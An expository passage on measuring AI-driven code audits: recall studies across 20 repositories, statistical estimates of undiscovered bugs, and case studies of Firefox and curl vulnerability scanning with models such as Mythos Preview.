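An attacker may also search in a different way from the fuzzer. The estimated chance that the next test finds something new covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that its tools can recognise. If a fuzzer never produces files above a certain size, that chance can fall to zero while a bug that only larger files trigger remains. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which critical bugs survived years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz. In one of them, the media framework GStreamer, a security researcher's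 audit found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024.

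## Ten identical AI audits of twenty code repositories

A language model can report any fault it can describe, whereas a fuzzer reports only the errors its tools can recognise. This makes it harder to know how many bugs a model could find and what share of them it has found. Measuring its recall requires an independently compiled list of bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) built such a list from bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. They gave AI agents each project's code as it stood on that date and counted how many of the listed bugs the agents found. They also ran one model's audit ten times without changing anything, to see what repetition adds.

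### Bugs that maintainers later fixed

The projects use Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and include a PDF viewer, a graph library and a web framework. Over the 18 months, their developers made 13,254 commits, or recorded changes to the code. A language model picked out 4,296 commits that fixed bugs and listed each bug separately. The researchers dropped any bug that they could not trace back to the January 2025 code or that a coding agent judged to be newer. After they merged duplicates, 2,457 bugs remained.

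Some of these entries are wrong. An AI review of the whole list rejected 8.5% of them, and a manual check of 100 rejected 12. The two checks agreed little better than chance on which entries were wrong, so the researchers kept every entry. If a tenth of the list is wrong, even a perfect auditor would have a recall of only about 90%.

Two descriptions of the same bug rarely use the same words, so the researchers matched findings to the list in two steps. A filter first discarded pairs with little in common in location, wording or code. A language model then judged, for each remaining pair, whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also fix the other. In a test on 307 findings with 67 known matches, the model found 65 or 66 of them on each of five attempts and made at most one false match. These errors are too few to affect the main results.

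### One session or 740 passes

The researchers first asked an agent to audit each whole repository in a single session. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, reported 65 bugs across the 20 repositories, about three each, and found 0.9% of the listed bugs. The 20 sessions cost about $1 in total, so the model stopped after very little searching.

The researchers then divided the 4,468 source files into 740 passes, each a separate session. They gave each of the largest and most connected files its own pass and grouped the rest by directory, with a median of seven files per group. An agent could still read the rest of the repository if needed.

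| Way of dividing the work | Luna: recall | Luna: findings | Luna: cost | Claude Sonnet 5: recall | Claude Sonnet 5: findings | Claude Sonnet 5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | 0.9% | 65 | $1 | 0.6% | 86 | $94 |
| 740 passes, short prompt | 5.8% | 1,826 | $18 | 5.3% | 1,656 | $487 |
| 740 passes, full instructions and background | 7.6% | 2,774 | $15 | 7.9% | 3,472 | $421 |

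The short prompt was almost the same as the one for a single session, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work. An agent auditing a whole repository chooses which files to read and when to stop, and Smyth and colleagues found that agents often leave files unopened. When a program divides the files among 740 passes, an agent that stops early neglects only a few.

Paina and colleagues compared ten models using the full instructions. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the listed bugs and cost $1,185. Recall rose almost in step with the number of findings a model reported. Precision, here the share of findings that match a listed bug, never exceeded 8.1%. Extra effort brought diminishing returns. Raising Luna from its lowest effort setting to its highest multiplied the cost by about 16, from $8 to $131, but only tripled recall, from 5.3% to 17.3%.

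### Why most unmatched findings are still real

The 7% precision counts only findings that match a list of bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months, so it does not mean that the other 93% were false alarms. A panel of AI judges examined 100 findings from each of nine models to see how many of the unlisted ones were real. Two judges tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code on realistic input, and two others considered it if the first two disagreed. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the list and 84% of those that did not.

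The panel was probably a little lenient. One researcher graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. In 131 cases both the researcher and the panel reached a decision, and they agreed on 122. In all nine disagreements, the panel had confirmed a bug that the researcher rejected. The researcher was also unsure about 43 findings, nearly a quarter of the sample. The panel's confirmation rate also varied by model, from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4. Most unmatched findings are therefore real, but the exact share is uncertain.

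Maintainers had not fixed these bugs yet, and may never do so. The researchers estimated from the pace of fixing during the 18 months that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs present in January 2025 within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. An auditor that reported exactly the bugs fixed within five or ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the 18-month list. Three curves that fit the 18 months about equally well put the number of bugs that maintainers would eventually fix at 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000.

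### What a recall of 21% means

The best run missed about four-fifths of the listed bugs, but it may have missed a larger or smaller share of the important ones. Recall weights every listed bug equally, so an incorrect type declaration that may never affect a running program counts as much as a crash. Maintainers fix bugs they know about and have time for, which aren't necessarily worse than the ones they leave alone.

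Agents and maintainers also deal with different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the list. Failure to handle one variant of a supported input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the list. The listed bugs were more likely to appear only on a particular platform or software version, or only when a person looked at the output.

Paina and colleagues argue that the list reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers had only lacked time, the bugs they left unfixed would resemble the ones they fixed. But the differences could also come from how people find bugs. Users run the software and complain about what they notice, while the agents mostly read code. A slightly wrong number may do more harm than a missing option and still draw no complaints. We can't tell from the list which bugs matter more, but it shows that these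 audits poorly predict what maintainers will have to fix next.

Recall also varied widely between projects. It averaged about 3% on sqlglot, which translates between SQL dialects, and over 40% on two smaller projects. Since sqlglot had more than a fifth of the listed bugs, it pulled the overall figure down. An auditor who applied the overall recall to another code base could be wrong by a large factor.

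### Estimating the total from two audits

An auditor normally has no list of later fixes, but it can run the audit twice and compare the results. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m already carry a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, then:

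total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, applied the method to inspections, in which several people read the same document for defects. Each inspector counts as a catch, and a defect that two inspectors report counts as a recapture. If one inspector finds 50 defects, another finds 40 and they share 20, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 70, so about 30 remain.

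In the ten identical audits, Luna reported an average of 2,636 distinct findings per run, and any other run repeated about 57% of them. The formula gives an estimated total of 2,636/0.57, or about 4,600 findings. Two runs together report about 3,800 distinct findings, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that roughly 850 were left. The ten runs together reported 7,472 distinct findings, far more than the estimated total.

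The formula assumes that the population stays the same between catches. This was true of Luna's runs, which all audited the same code, but would not have been true of the AEGIS audit, where repairs followed each round. The formula also assumes that every target is equally easy to catch, which is not true here.

Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and each run has a 0.9 chance of finding each bug in the easy half and a 0.1 chance of finding each bug in the hard half. An average run finds 500 bugs. Two runs share an average of 500 × 0.81 + 500 × 0.01, or 410, so the formula gives a total of about 610. Nearly all the shared bugs are easy ones, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Ten runs would find about 826 bugs, well above the estimated total, as Luna's did.

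In general, the estimate equals the true total times the square of the average detection probability, divided by the average of the squared probabilities. It matches the true total only if all the probabilities are equal, and otherwise it is too low. If they follow the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution used earlier for correlated misses, the estimate is two-thirds of the true total.

Some bugs in the repository audits were much easier to find than others. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a listed bug that none of nine Luna runs had found, and an 87% chance if all nine had found it. Bugs that were hard for one model were therefore mostly hard for the others too.

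Briand and colleagues compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and the errors were large with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a method that assumes equally able inspectors but allows some defects to be easier to find than others, and these assumptions fit repeated runs of one model well.

Unequal detectability is a common reason ecologists underestimate animal populations, according to *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014). The paper, which counts black bears from DNA samples, also deals with mistaken identity. If a laboratory misreads a sample, a bear already counted can look like a new one, which makes the estimate too high. Auditors similarly overcount bugs when they fail to notice that two reports describe the same one. Paina and colleagues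 merged 27,737 reports into the 7,472 distinct findings and may have missed some duplicates.

### A pool of findings with no visible bottom

To estimate how many findings Luna might eventually report, the researchers counted how many appeared in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on up to ten, then fitted three models to these counts.

The simplest model assumes a fixed pool of findings, each with the same chance of appearing in a run. The best fit gives a chance of about 35% and a pool of 7,577 findings, which would leave only about 105 unfound after ten runs. The model predicts that runs six to ten would add about 790 findings, but they added 1,783, raising the total from 5,689 to 7,472. It also predicts that essentially no finding would appear in all ten runs, but Luna kept reporting a stable core of findings.

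The beta-binomial model keeps the fixed pool but lets findings differ in how often they appear. It fits much better, though still badly. The fitting procedure pushed one of the model's parameters to the lowest value the researchers allowed, at which almost everything in the pool has practically no chance of being reported. The estimated size of the pool therefore depends on that arbitrary limit instead of on the data.

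The model that did fit, called a stable-beta process, has no fixed pool. It assumes an infinite number of possible findings, most of them so rare that any one run reports only a finite number. It has three parameters:

| Parameter | Value for Luna | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2,644 | The average number of findings per run |
| Concentration | 0.25 | The overlap between runs, which shrinks as this value rises |
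| Discount, σ | 0.29 | How many very rare findings there are |

The expected number of findings that two runs share is the mass times (1 − σ), divided by one plus the concentration. For Luna that is about 1,500, which matches the observed overlap of 57%. On Luna's runs, a goodness-of-fit test strongly rejected both fixed-pool models but did not reject the stable-beta process (p = 0.064). It also did not reject the process for five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (p = 0.36), for which σ was 0.26.

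After many runs, the number of distinct findings grows in proportion to r^σ, where r is the number of runs. With σ at 0.29, doubling the number of runs eventually adds about 22% to the total, however many there have already been. The fitted values imply this progress:

| Runs | New findings in the latest run | Distinct findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,644 | 2,644 |
| 2 | 1,140 | 3,780 |
| 5 | 510 | 5,680 |
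| 10 | 300 | 7,470 |
| 20 | 180 | 9,650 |
| 100 | 55 | 16,700 |

The totals for five and ten runs almost exactly match what Luna produced, while the last two rows are extrapolations. The discovery rate falls steadily, but the decline never indicates a final total.

Ten runs cannot show that the pool of possible findings is infinite. Suppose Luna could never report a finding that has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a run. Under the fitted model, about 54,000 possible findings would remain, and ten runs would be expected to report only about 22 fewer findings than if the pool were infinite, which is too small a difference to detect. The data support a very long tail of rare findings but don't establish how long it is.

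*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests a way around this problem. When some animals are harder to catch than others, estimating only the number whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold is much less error-prone than estimating the whole population. For Luna, the fitted model implies about 2,000 findings with more than a 50% chance of appearing in a run and 5,200 with more than a 10% chance. Ten runs would miss any given finding in the first group less than 0.1% of the time. An auditor could therefore claim to have nearly all the findings that Luna would report in more than half its runs. The code may still contain any number of bugs that Luna rarely or never reports.

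### Telling new findings from true ones

A code base contains a finite number of real bugs, but there may be no limit to the ways a model can misread it. If the number of distinct findings keeps growing, a rising share of them must eventually be false. With U real bugs and K distinct findings, the false share is at least 1 − U/K. Nobody knows how many real bugs the 20 repositories contain, but suppose there were 10,000. All 7,472 findings from ten runs could then be real, while at least 40% of the 16,700 projected for 100 runs would be false. This minimum applies only to the merged list, because each run could report the same real bugs.

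An operator therefore can't decide whether to stop from a falling discovery rate alone. The operator also needs to know what share of the latest new findings is real, for example by checking a sample of them. Luna's tenth run cost about $15 and added roughly 300 new findings. At the AI panel's average of $0.86 per finding, checking them all would cost about $250.

The five runs of Muse Spark give a rough idea of how the share of findings that are true changes with repetition. An average run found about 5.0 listed bugs per 100 distinct findings, while the four further runs added about 3.6 per 100. The later findings were therefore less likely to match a bug that maintainers fixed, but they were still useful and may have included many real bugs that were not on the list. The panel judged findings only from single runs, so its 84% figure does not apply to findings that first appear after several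 runs.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured both kinds of change on short Python programs with hidden tests. 110 of the programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 passed both. A single reading by an AI auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings from three models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

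Of the programs that the first eight readings had not flagged, later readings flagged about 26% of the defective ones and 24% of the correct ones, so a new flag was almost no evidence that a program was defective. The auditor was still finding defects, but an operator could no longer tell them from false alarms without checking. The readings came from different models, so repeating one model may not give the same result. Some flags on correct programs may also have been justified. Dong examined 20 of these programs and found two that disagreed with the reference solution on an input from the auditor's report.

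Operators can trade recall for precision by choosing how often a finding must recur before they keep it. Keeping every finding from the five Muse Spark runs raised recall from an average of 15.9% to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings common to all ten Luna runs raised precision against the list from 7.0% to 10.5% but lowered recall.

A finding that recurs across runs can still be false. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, findings that matched a conventional scanner's recurred more reliably than the rest. But in one test program, all 25 runs, five by each of five Claude configurations, reported an SQL injection that did not exist. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list. In another program, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed and that was probably real, so a rule that kept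 only recurring findings would have kept both reports.

### Ten scans of Pillow

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026) ran a similar experiment with a more tightly controlled detector in *The History Is the Detector*, scanning an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. Their system turns past security fixes into rules that pick out suspicious places in the code, and a small language model, gpt-5-mini, judges each one. The model received the same 8,115 candidates in every scan, yet 55 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in only one scan and only 56 appeared in all ten.

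| | Luna on 20 repositories | gpt-5-mini on Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per run | 2,636 | 134 |
| Share that another run repeats | 57% | 79% |
| Total estimated from two runs | 4,600 | 170 |
| Distinct findings after five runs | 5,689 | 208 |
| Distinct findings after ten runs | 7,472 | 243 |

An estimate from two scans would again have been much too low. The findings levelled off sooner than Luna's, probably in part because gpt-5-mini answered the same questions about 8,115 fixed candidates each time and could not report any other location, while Luna could report anything it noticed. Most of the variation came from borderline cases, since 93.1% of the candidates got the same verdict in all ten scans. The model judged candidates in small batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together, so the findings were not fully independent.

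Wu and colleagues estimated the total with Chao2, a formula that uses the number of findings seen in exactly one run (f₁) and in exactly two (f₂). After r runs, it estimates the number still unseen as:

(r − 1)/r × f₁² / (2f₂)

The Chao2 estimate was a total of about 302, so the ten scans had found about 80% of what the detector could report. But Chao2 is better treated as a lower limit when some findings are easier to detect than others. Applied to the counts that the fitted model implies for Luna, it gives about 4,650 after two runs, 8,200 after five and 11,000 after ten. An estimate that keeps rising as runs are added should not be used to claim that the search has found everything.

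The 302 findings are unconfirmed because the repeated scans stopped before the stage at which the system tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a running program. In scans of 14 other projects, the system examined 2,125 findings at that stage, rejected 1,099 and obtained runtime evidence for 644.

Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in this version of Pillow. Only five were among the 8,115 candidates, because the rules had never picked out 14 and a filter had removed two. A typical scan reported one of the five, and the ten scans together reported four. Repeating the scan therefore found most of the vulnerabilities that the detector could report, but no number of further scans could have found the other 16.

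## Firefox and the claim that its defects can all be found

The scans of Pillow could never have found most of its vulnerabilities, but Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of the Firefox web browser, is more optimistic about newer detectors. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), he argued that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.) Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, had just found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

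### From 22 vulnerabilities to 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla's early experiments with AI audits used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which raised too many false alarms to be practical. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla bugs that it had found with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and this work led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own auditing system, which it ran first on Opus 4.6 and later on Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed the 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the vulnerability.

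Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives their sources:

| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system running other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
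| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in April 2026, almost 20 times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

A high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as a memory error and doesn't usually check whether the bug is exploitable. Firefox also displays each site in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker normally needs a second bug to escape it.

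### Why Holley thinks the search can finish

Until recently, defenders relied heavily on automated tools such as fuzzers, which test some parts of a browser much better than others. Expert researchers could find what the fuzzers missed by reasoning through the source code, but they were few and the work was slow. An attacker needed only one bug and could spend months looking for it. Holley argues that a model able to reason through code as well as the best researchers removes the attacker's advantage, because it lets defenders make the same discoveries with little effort.

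Holley reports that Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot. Some bugs might still be beyond both people and current models, but Holley doubts it, because an elite researcher could have found everything the model found, and Firefox is designed to be modular so that people can reason about whether it is correct. If all of Firefox's defects are comprehensible, and a model can find every comprehensible kind, defenders can keep searching until they have found them all.

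Defenders would also gain a great deal before reaching that point. Suppose an attack needs one bug in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox, and there are ten of each. An attacker then has 100 possible pairs. Fixing 80% of each kind leaves two of each, or four pairs.

Every program has a finite number of defects, so the argument depends on whether the model can find each one. Holley's evidence is mostly about kinds of defect, and a model that can find every kind may still miss most bugs of some kinds. If one scan has a 1% chance of catching a particular bug, it takes about 300 independent scans to have a 95% chance of catching it. The comparison with human researchers also covers only bugs that somebody has found, so it leaves out any that both people and current models miss.

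Holley also acknowledges in a footnote that if AI tools write code that people can no longer follow, bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

Some of the best evidence that Firefox lacks a particular kind of bug comes from failed searches for it. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox through prototype pollution, which means tampering with the template objects from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla responded by making those templates unchangeable by default in the privileged part of the browser. It later saw in its logs that AI agents had tried this route many times and been stopped by the new defence. These failures are much stronger evidence than an unexplained clean scan because the reason for them is known. But defences can have bugs too. One of the bugs found by AI exploited a gap in the checks around RLBox,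 which isolates third-party libraries inside Firefox.

Mozilla has not claimed to have found every bug in any version of Firefox. Two weeks after announcing the 271 vulnerabilities, it wrote that it had not yet found all of the browser's latent bugs.

### Checking the findings

Mozilla's system runs many agents in parallel, each on a temporary virtual machine with one target file. In the prompt, Mozilla essentially tells the agent that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. A given file may well have no bug, but the claim gives the agent a reason not to stop early. The claim also makes the agent's own opinion less useful as evidence, since Chen and colleagues found that agents rarely contradict a claim that a bug exists.

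Mozilla relies on the test case instead. The agent has to run it and reproduce the problem, and the system discards suspicions that no test can confirm. When testing for a sandbox escape, the agent may rewrite parts of Firefox as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken control of that process. One successful test was a small web page that overflowed a 16-bit field by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. After the agents finish, the system removes duplicates of known bugs, and engineers assess and fix the rest.

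Anthropic checked its findings in a similar way. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6 and that all of them were real. They credit AddressSanitizer, which reliably separates real memory errors from false ones. With so few false alarms to review, running more scans is worthwhile.

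The filter also lowers sensitivity, because it removes real bugs that the agent suspected but could not reproduce. AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors, so an agent needs another test for flaws such as one site reading another's data.

### Which file to search next

Mozilla chose its target files and functions using both human judgement and automated signals. In the work Carlini and colleagues describe, Claude first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then worked down the list from the highest ratings, each concentrating on a different file. Giving them different files also stopped them from reporting the same bug hundreds of times.

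This is close to the first step of Blackwell's rule, except that the rule also accounts for the sensitivity and cost of a scan in each file. A long file full of subtle timing bugs may deserve a 5 and still be a poor place to start if the agent rarely catches such bugs and each scan is expensive.

The rule also recalculates after every clean scan, so it may send the agent back to the same file before it moves down the list. Suppose a file rated 5 has a 50% chance of containing a single bug, a file rated 3 has a 10% chance, and scans of both cost the same. If a scan catches 30% of bugs on average, the first scan of the lower-rated file has a 3% chance of success. The table compares that with repeated scans of the higher-rated file, assuming all earlier ones were clean:

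| Scan of the file rated 5 | Chance of success if misses are independent | Chance of success if half the possible bugs are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15% | 15% |
| 2nd | 12% | 7% |
| 3rd | 10% | 3.0% |
| 4th | 8% | 1.3% |
| 7th | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 8th | 2.3% | below 0.1% |

In the last column, half the bugs are undetectable and each scan has a 60% chance of catching one of the others, so the average is still 30%. The agent should scan the higher-rated file seven times before trying the other if misses are independent, but only about three times if half the bugs are undetectable. If the sensitivity were 90% and misses were independent, one scan of the higher-rated file would be enough, and the agent should go straight down the list.

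If the same model rates and searches the files, and it doesn't recognise what makes a file dangerous, it may rate that file 1 and not scan it before the budget runs out. Even if it did scan the file, it might miss the bug. An operator could use a small part of the budget to scan randomly chosen low-rated files, preferably with a different model. If those scans find as many bugs as scans of files rated 4, the ratings are not working.

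### What 271 finds say about how many are left

Finding 271 vulnerabilities can be a sign that few remain or that many do, depending on the prior for the total. Suppose a search catches each vulnerability independently with a sensitivity of 0.8. This sensitivity and the priors are invented, so the following figures are illustrations, not estimates for Firefox.

If the total number of bugs is known, each one found leaves one fewer to find, as when someone plants 300 bugs and counts how many an auditor recovers.

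Now suppose the total follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100. This describes a program with very many places where a bug could be, each with a small, independent chance of containing one. As in the proofreading example, the number of bugs found is then independent of the number missed, so the expected number left is 20 however many the search finds.

In a real audit, the mean is itself uncertain, since nobody knows in advance how careful the programmers were. A gamma distribution can represent this uncertainty. With shape 1 and rate 0.01, it has an average of 100 but leaves a 10% chance that the mean is above 230. After k finds, Bayes' rule gives a new gamma distribution with shape 1 + k and rate 0.01 + 0.8. Its average is the shape divided by the rate, and the search misses a fifth of all vulnerabilities, so:

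expected number left = 0.2 × (1 + k) / 0.81

| Prior for the total | Left after 22 finds | Left after 271 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 300 | 278 | 29 |
| Poisson with a mean of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Poisson with an uncertain mean (gamma) | 6 | 67 |

Under the gamma prior, the expected number of remaining defects rises by about one for every four found. This prior suits an unfamiliar code base best. The fixed Poisson prior predicts about 80 finds, which would make 271 almost impossible, so an auditor who started with it would have to abandon it.

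The more defects a search finds, the less reason there is to conclude that it found them all. Under the gamma prior, the probability that none remain is about 80% if the search finds none, 0.6% if it finds 22 and effectively zero if it finds 271.

The assumed sensitivity matters even more than the choice between these priors. With the gamma prior and 271 finds, about 14 vulnerabilities remain if the sensitivity is 0.95, and about 610 if it is 0.3.

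The Firefox audits show how wrong an assumed sensitivity can be. If the search behind February's 22 fixes had a sensitivity of 0.8, it would have left about six vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found 271 more. If all 271 were already in the code during the first search, that search's sensitivity was at most 22 out of 293, or under 8%. The two searches may have differed in scope and effort as well as in the model, so this figure doesn't measure Opus 4.6 itself.

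An operator can check an assumed sensitivity by fixing what the first search found and running the same search again. If the sensitivity is 0.8 and misses are independent, a search that found 271 vulnerabilities should find about 54 more the second time. If it finds 190, the sensitivity is closer to 0.3. A second count near zero would be harder to interpret, because the search may miss the same vulnerabilities both times.

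### Whether the counts are falling

If Mozilla were running out of vulnerabilities to find, it should eventually have fewer to fix. The late-September release fixed 76 (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). In November, Firefox 160 fixed 99 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026).

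| Period | Security fixes in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026 | more than 167 |
| November 2026 | at least 209 |

The October figure covers only Firefox 159, although Firefox 158 also came out that month, and the November figure leaves out two smaller updates. The counts are probably well below April's peak, but they are still many times the 2025 average and show no clear decline during the autumn. Totals for May to August are missing, so it is unclear how quickly the counts fell from the peak.

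Changes in Mozilla's practices make the releases harder to compare. Since September, it has released new versions more often, now every two weeks, so each one covers a shorter period. It also now gives every bug its own advisory, according to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), whereas Firefox 150 grouped 316 internally discovered bugs under three CVE numbers. April's 423 was already a count of individual bugs, so it is roughly comparable with the later totals, but the 76 in late September may not be. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security, partly because companies need not assign numbers to vulnerabilities they discover themselves.

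The number of fixes also depends on how much work people put in. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort that peaked in April, and a lower number afterwards could mean less searching or slower repairs.

High-severity bugs made up 66% of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 and 65% of the 167 in Firefox 159, though the later figure includes bugs from every source. There is no sign in these figures that serious bugs are running out before minor ones.

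### Old code, new code and better detectors

Developers add vulnerabilities while auditors remove them, so the number found each month need not fall to zero even if the search of old code is going well. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 old vulnerabilities, developers add 20 a month, and each month's search catches 30% of those present. The search finds 306 in the first month and 68 in the sixth, and eventually settles at 20 a month, the rate at which developers add them, with about 47 remaining after each search. A search that catches only 10% a month would also settle at 20, but with 180 remaining. A steady count therefore shows how fast developers add vulnerabilities, but not how many are left.

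Separating old code from new gives a better test of depletion. Ozment and Schechter (2006) did this in *Milk or Wine* for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They studied seven and a half years of vulnerability reports, starting in 1998, and traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became significantly less frequent over time, which supports the idea that people can deplete the defects in a fixed body of code. But depletion was slow, as the median lifetime of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years.

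Fewer reports could also mean that the available detectors had found most of what they could. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the part of OpenBSD that acknowledges network packets. The code did not check that the start of an acknowledged range was plausible, so an attacker could crash the system with a value far enough out of range to overflow two comparisons and appear to be both below one limit and above another. The flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but the searches of those years missed it. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings.

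A better detector can find more defects in the same code. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

Other detectors continued to find bugs in Firefox after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some may have been in code written since April, but unless nearly all were, Mozilla's earlier searches had missed bugs that another model could find.

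These finds are compatible with Holley's forecast, which allows for better models and much more searching. But they are evidence against treating a falling number of finds from one model as a sign that almost all the defects have been found. In May, Mozilla planned to start scanning each change as it enters the code, which could reduce the number of new vulnerabilities. Its counts would then be a better test of the forecast if it also published how long each newly found flaw had been in the code.

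## curl and the scanners that reported nothing more

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has more than twenty billion installations because other software uses its library, libcurl. The project already publishes how long each of its vulnerabilities had been in the code. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, wrote about its AI scans throughout 2026. On 24 August he reported that scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI could find no more vulnerabilities in curl. By the middle of October, a scanner from a smaller company, AISLE, had found 24.

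### One vulnerability in May

curl had been through years of fuzzing and several AI scans before anyone tried Anthropic's Mythos model on it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimates that earlier AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. On 6 May he received the report of a Mythos scan, which someone else with access to the model had run for him. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

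The report also listed the parts of curl that the scan had covered, including all three versions of HTTP and the code that reuses network connections, and said that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. On 24 June, curl published 18 vulnerabilities. One was a use-after-free error in the HTTP/2 code, in which the program keeps using memory it has already released. According to *CVEs*, curl's official list, it dated from version 7.88.0, released in 2023. Another was a flaw in connection reuse that dated from March 2001 and was the oldest ever reported in curl, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, of 26 June 2026. Mythos had therefore missed both flaws even though its scan covered the areas that contained them.

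Some of June's finds came from extra searching. AISLE (2026), which had reported six of the 18, says that Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a wave of research on curl. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. By 12 June, when Stenberg wrote his letter, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

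In May, Stenberg wrote that the end was not yet in sight and that he hoped to repeat the scans until the tools truly stopped finding problems. Two of the tools stopped finding problems in August.

### Twenty-nine reports after an empty list

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg feared an avalanche when it reopened on 3 August, but his letters of August 2026 describe seven reports in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, and no new confirmations in the second. On 24 August he wrote that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find no more, and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Outside researchers and AI scanners both seemed to be running out of things to report.

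AISLE then scanned the same code. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026), of AISLE, recounts that Stenberg posted the score the next day as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Six of the 29 reports became published vulnerabilities in the 2 September release, all of low severity. AISLE sells these scans, so it has an interest in the comparison, but curl's own team decided which reports were vulnerabilities.

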